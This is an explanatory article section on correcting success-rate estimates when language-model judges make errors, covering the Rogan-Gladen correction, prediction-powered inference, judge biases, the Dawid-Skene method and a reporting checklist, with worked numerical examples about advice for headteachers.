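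The late result is still useful because researchers can compare it with the verdicts people gave at the start. Suppose experts approved 100 reading policies and, ten years later, 70 had worked by the standard agreed beforehand. That is evidence of how often the experts' approval is right, which is useful because they may still be judging policies after the AI systems have changed. But they may not judge new systems' policies as accurately, just as the automated judge of freelance work proved too lenient with newer models. Researchers therefore need to keep checking judges against later outcomes, using systems as recent as the delay allows.

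## Estimating a success rate with an imperfect judge

A team that knows how often its judge is wrong can correct the judge's score. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 pieces of advice for headteachers, and a language model acting as judge accepts 60% of them. Experts have time to grade only 100, which the team picks at random. The team wants to know what share of the advice is good.

### Correcting for known error rates

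A judge's sensitivity, Se, is the share of good work that it accepts. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of bad work that it rejects. If a share p of all the work is good, the judge correctly accepts p × Se and mistakenly accepts (1 − p)(1 − Sp). The total share it accepts is therefore

q = p × Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp),

and solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' work.

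Suppose tests on an earlier system found that the judge accepts 90% of good advice and rejects 70% of bad advice. Then

p = (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30/0.60 = 0.50,

so half of the advice is good. But if the judge rejects only 60% of this system's bad advice, the answer is 0.20/0.50 = 0.40. (METR's division by its human-patch baseline is the special case in which Sp is 1.)

The raw acceptance rate can also be too low. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, the rate overstates the true share of good advice when that share is below 75% and understates it when the share is above 75%. Raw scores also make systems look more alike than they are. If 50% of one system's advice is good and 70% of another's is, this judge accepts 60% and 72%, which shrinks the gap from 20 points to 12.

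The correction divides by Se + Sp − 1, known as Youden's J, so its reliability depends on J. When J is 0, the judge accepts good and bad work equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about p. When J is small, the division magnifies every error in the other numbers. In every row of the table, half of the work is good, and the last column shows the estimate if the team overestimates the specificity by 5 percentage points.

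| Se | Sp | J | Standard error from 1,000 verdicts, error rates known | Estimate if Sp is 5 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.8 points | 53% |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 2.6 points | 54% |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 5.2 points | 57% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 15.7 points | 67% |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 31.6 points | 75% |

The formula can give an impossible answer. If the judge in the running example had accepted only 25% of the advice, the estimated success rate would be −8%. A judge with a specificity of 0.70 should accept 30% of the advice even if all of it is bad, so either the low acceptance rate was due to chance or the error rates are wrong.

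### Biased judges and old error rates

A judge's specificity can fall from 0.70 to 0.60 without any change in the judge. Suppose it rejects 80% of bad advice that is short but only 50% of bad advice that is long. If two thirds of the earlier system's bad advice was short, its specificity was

2/3 × 0.80 + 1/3 × 0.50 = 0.70.

If the new system writes longer advice and only a third of its bad advice is short, the judge's specificity is 0.60. The old error rates were correct when the team measured them, but using them now gives an estimated success rate of 50% when the true rate is 40%.

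Many model judges have biases of this kind. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on pairs of answers with essentially the same content, so a fair judge would declare a tie. Each score in the table is the share of verdicts favouring one version minus the share favouring the other.

| Judge | Preference for formatted over plain text | Preference for the longer answer |
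|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting may make an answer easier to read, but this probably doesn't explain most of the judges' preference for it. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time.

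The evidence on position bias, a judge's tendency to favor an answer because it comes first or second, is mixed. Soumik found almost none when the two answers were identical, but that is an easy test because a judge that notices they are identical can call a tie. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the order of two different answers was swapped. A judge that chose at random would reverse only half the time, so the order itself must have decided many of the verdicts. The judges were open models from 2024, and current models may do better.

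Awuni and colleagues also found that judges gave answers from their own model family 6.7 percentage points more support than other judges gave the same answers. Holding the answers fixed was essential because differences in answer quality can look like bias. When the team instead compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for other families, Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi almost neutral, mainly because Qwen's answers were better. No model in that experiment graded its own answers, but *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges of images and text tend to give their own output higher scores. Length also swayed those judges more easily than order did.

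Shared mistakes can also favour some systems. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have made the same mistake. The paper therefore recommends measuring error rates separately for each pair of model and judge.

Ignoring this advice can reverse the ranking of two models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges grade two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

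| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate expert labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Correcting both models with the same error rates gave a much worse result than no correction. The last method, explained below, gave the right winner but too large a lead. When a judge is this poor, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for the method with the most convenient answer.

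Reusing error rates is sometimes reasonable. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar. A labelled sample of 164 pairs gave a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, and the study used these rates to correct the results for 65,704 pairs. The paper notes that this assumes constant error rates, but with a J of 0.84, a small change in those rates would have a limited effect on the corrected results.

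Adjusting a judge's stated confidence is riskier when the adjustment was fitted on data from a different domain. In one set of results in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), such adjustments worsened the judge's Brier score by 0.018 on average, whereas an adjustment fitted in the new domain improved it by 0.118.

When the judge's error rate depends on something measurable, such as length, a team can estimate it separately for short and long work and correct each group's results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its method that does this. The judge may also change when its developer updates it, so the team can keep a fixed set of old work and have the judge grade it again whenever scores shift. If its verdicts on the old work have changed too, the shift in scores may not reflect a change in the system being tested.

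### Adding expert grades

The safest way to find the judge's errors on this system is to use the 100 pieces that experts graded. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Experts accept | Experts reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 44 | 16 | 60 |
| Judge rejects | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The sensitivity is 44/48, or 0.92, and the specificity is 36/52, or 0.69. The judge disagrees with the experts on 20 pieces, 16 of which it accepted and they rejected. Cohen's kappa would not show this bias towards accepting.

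Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct for such a lean without calculating sensitivity or specificity. They take the judge's average verdict on the work that experts haven't graded and add the average difference between expert and judge on the work that both have graded. If the judge also accepts 60% of the other 900 pieces, the estimate is

0.60 + (4 − 16)/100 = 0.60 − 0.12 = 0.48.

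The standard error has one part from the differences and another from the judge's verdicts. The difference is 1 or −1 for 20 pieces and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.20 − 0.12² ≈ 0.186. The variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. The standard error is therefore

√(0.186/100 + 0.24/900) ≈ 0.046.

The 100 expert grades alone also give an estimate of 0.48, with a standard error of √(0.48 × 0.52/100) ≈ 0.050. Reducing that to 0.046 without the judge would take about 18 more expert grades, so the judge's 900 other verdicts add about as much precision as 18 expert grades. If the judge disagreed with the experts on only 5% of the work, and was too lenient as often as it was too strict, the standard error would be about 0.028. Matching that with expert grades alone would take about 320 of them.

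A worse judge can do harm. If it disagreed on 30% of the work with the same average difference, the standard error would be 0.056, and the team would do better to ignore it. A tuned version of the method, often called PPI++, prevents this by giving the judge a weight λ:

estimate = experts' average + λ × (judge's average on the other 900 − judge's average on the 100).

The original method uses λ = 1, and λ = 0 ignores the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate, and that a suitable λ gives a variance no larger than that of the expert grades alone. The best value here is about 0.57.

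| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 0.60 | 0.015 |
| 100 expert grades alone | 0.48 | 0.050 |
| Rogan-Gladen, error rates from the 100 pieces | 0.48 | 0.069 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.48 | 0.046 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.48 | 0.040 |

The uncorrected judge's estimate has the smallest standard error, but it is wrong. Rogan-Gladen does worse than the expert grades alone because it estimates two error rates from a small sample and then divides by a J of 0.61. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples the original prediction-powered estimate always has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen.

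Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan-Gladen estimator gives a better estimate than using the same number of expert grades directly. If half of the work is good and the judge is equally accurate on good and bad work, the judge must be right more than 85% of the time for the estimator to do better, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. None of the seven judges they tested against people's votes on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

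Better statistics can't remove the need for experts. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, cites a proof by Florian Dorner and colleagues that if the judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. *Who Drifted* (2026) found a similar limit when it calibrated a cheap judge against a stronger one. Calibration removed the cheap judge's upward bias, but its scores for verbosity still contained almost no useful information.

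Rogan-Gladen has an advantage when the team has expert grades only for an earlier system and the judge's error rates are the same for both systems. Suppose 80% of the earlier system's advice was good. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, the judge accepted 78% of that advice, so the average difference between expert and judge was +0.02. Adding this to the judge's 0.60 acceptance rate for the new system gives 0.62, while Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 0.50. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found an average Rogan-Gladen bias below 0.007 in tests where only the share of good work changed. But a new system may also write longer or more polished advice, which could change the judge's error rates, so a fresh random sample of expert grades is usually safer than reusing the old difference or the old error rates.

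All these methods treat the expert grade as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that experts agree or settle their disagreements by a rule fixed in advance. The 48% is therefore an estimate of how much of the advice these experts would accept under that rule.

### When there is no trusted grade

Sometimes a team has verdicts from several judges but no grade it trusts. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to estimate each judge's error rates from how the judges' verdicts agree and differ. Their model assumes that each piece of work is either good or bad, and that the judges make mistakes independently of one another within each of those two groups.

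Three judges can produce eight patterns of verdicts. The shares of these patterns add up to 1, so only seven are independent. There are also seven unknowns: three sensitivities, three specificities and the share of good work. The usual procedure starts with the majority verdicts as a provisional answer key and marks each judge against it. It then recalculates the probability that each piece of work is good, giving more weight to the judges that seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

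A simpler case shows why this can work. Suppose each judge is as accurate on good work as on bad. Two judges with accuracies a₁ and a₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

Let x = 2a − 1 for each judge and m = 2 × agreement − 1 for each pair. Then m₁₂ = x₁x₂, and the same holds for the other pairs, so

x₁ = √(m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃).

If the three pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of the 1,000 pieces, the values of m are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then x₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32/0.24) = 0.8, so the first judge is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% and 70% for the second and third judges. The negative square root fits equally well but would mean that the judges are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, so ruling it out requires an assumption. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), for example, chooses the solution that agrees with the majority votes.

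When two judges make the same mistakes, the formula can rate them above a more accurate judge that doesn't share those mistakes. Suppose the first judge is still right 90% of the time, but the other two are right 70% of the time and always make the same mistakes, perhaps because both reward a confident tone. The first judge agrees with each of them on 66% of the pieces, and the other two agree with each other on every piece. The formula now gives x₁ = √(0.32 × 0.32/1) = 0.32, an accuracy of 66%, and it gives the other two an accuracy of 100%.

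Real judges share many mistakes. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were related, with the majority of 100 people's answers as the standard. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The Dawid-Skene method got 70.7% of the answers right, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. On another set of questions it did slightly better than the vote, at 89.5% against 88.7%.

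More capable judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. Adding models of different ability increased the independent information, though the majority vote of the three strong models remained slightly more accurate. Using a different kind of judge may not help much either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors of a cheaper type of grader.

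*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) proposes a more cautious approach that calculates, without assuming the judges' errors are independent, which error rates are possible. If two judges disagree on 300 of the 1,000 pieces, exactly one of them is wrong each time, so they can't both be more than 85% accurate. This can show that at least one judge is unreliable but never that a judge is good, because two judges that agree on everything could both be wrong.

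### Reporting a range

The methods so far assume that each piece of advice is either good or bad. If the experts disagree about what good advice is, the true share of good advice depends on the criterion. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) found that when several ratings of the same item can be correct, how researchers handle this affects which judge they choose and what they conclude about the systems it grades.

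A team can instead write down each defensible criterion, have experts apply each one to the same sample, and correct the score separately for each criterion. Suppose the team does this for its own system and a rival's.

| Criterion | Own system | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Advice should improve how accurately pupils decode words | 60% | 54% |
| Advice should keep pupils reading for pleasure | 42% | 50% |
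| Advice should do both | 34% | 43% |

The team's own system scores between 34% and 60%, depending on the criterion. If each figure has a margin of error of about 9 points, the full range is 25% to 69%. The gap between 34% and 60% comes from disagreement over the criterion, while more expert grades would reduce the margins of error. Averaging the first two rows would give the systems 51% and 52% and hide that each is better by one standard. A TrueSkill rating fitted to judges with different tastes has the same problem.

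Systems should be compared criterion by criterion, because their ranges can overlap even when one system scores higher on every criterion. A third system that scored 65%, 47% and 39% would have a range that overlaps with the first system's, but would beat it by 5 points each time. If a larger sample confirmed that lead, people who disagreed about the criterion could still agree on which system to choose.

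No formula determines which criteria are defensible. The team should choose them before it sees any scores, because otherwise it could drop the ones that make its system look bad. It should also involve the people affected, such as parents, because leaving out their criteria may make the range of estimated success rates too narrow.

The judge's error rates can be uncertain in the same way. If the team has no fresh expert grades and believes only that the specificity is between 0.60 and 0.70, it should report that 40% to 50% of the advice is good, before allowing for sampling error.

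### A checklist for designers

1. State the criterion. Before grading starts, write down what counts as success and who decides when experts disagree. If there is more than one defensible criterion, list them all.
2. Measure the judge's error. Have experts grade a random sample of each system's work without seeing the judge's verdicts. Report the sensitivity and specificity for each system, with their margins of error. Check whether verdicts change with length, formatting or order, and whether the judge favours its own model family. Repeat the measurement when the system, the judge or the subject changes.
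3. Correct the score. With fresh expert grades, use tuned prediction-powered inference. Use Rogan-Gladen with older error rates only if there is good evidence that they still apply. If sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, rely on the expert grades.
4. Report the remaining range. Give a corrected score and a margin of error for each criterion, compare systems one criterion at a time, and publish the individual expert grades so that others can recalculate the result.
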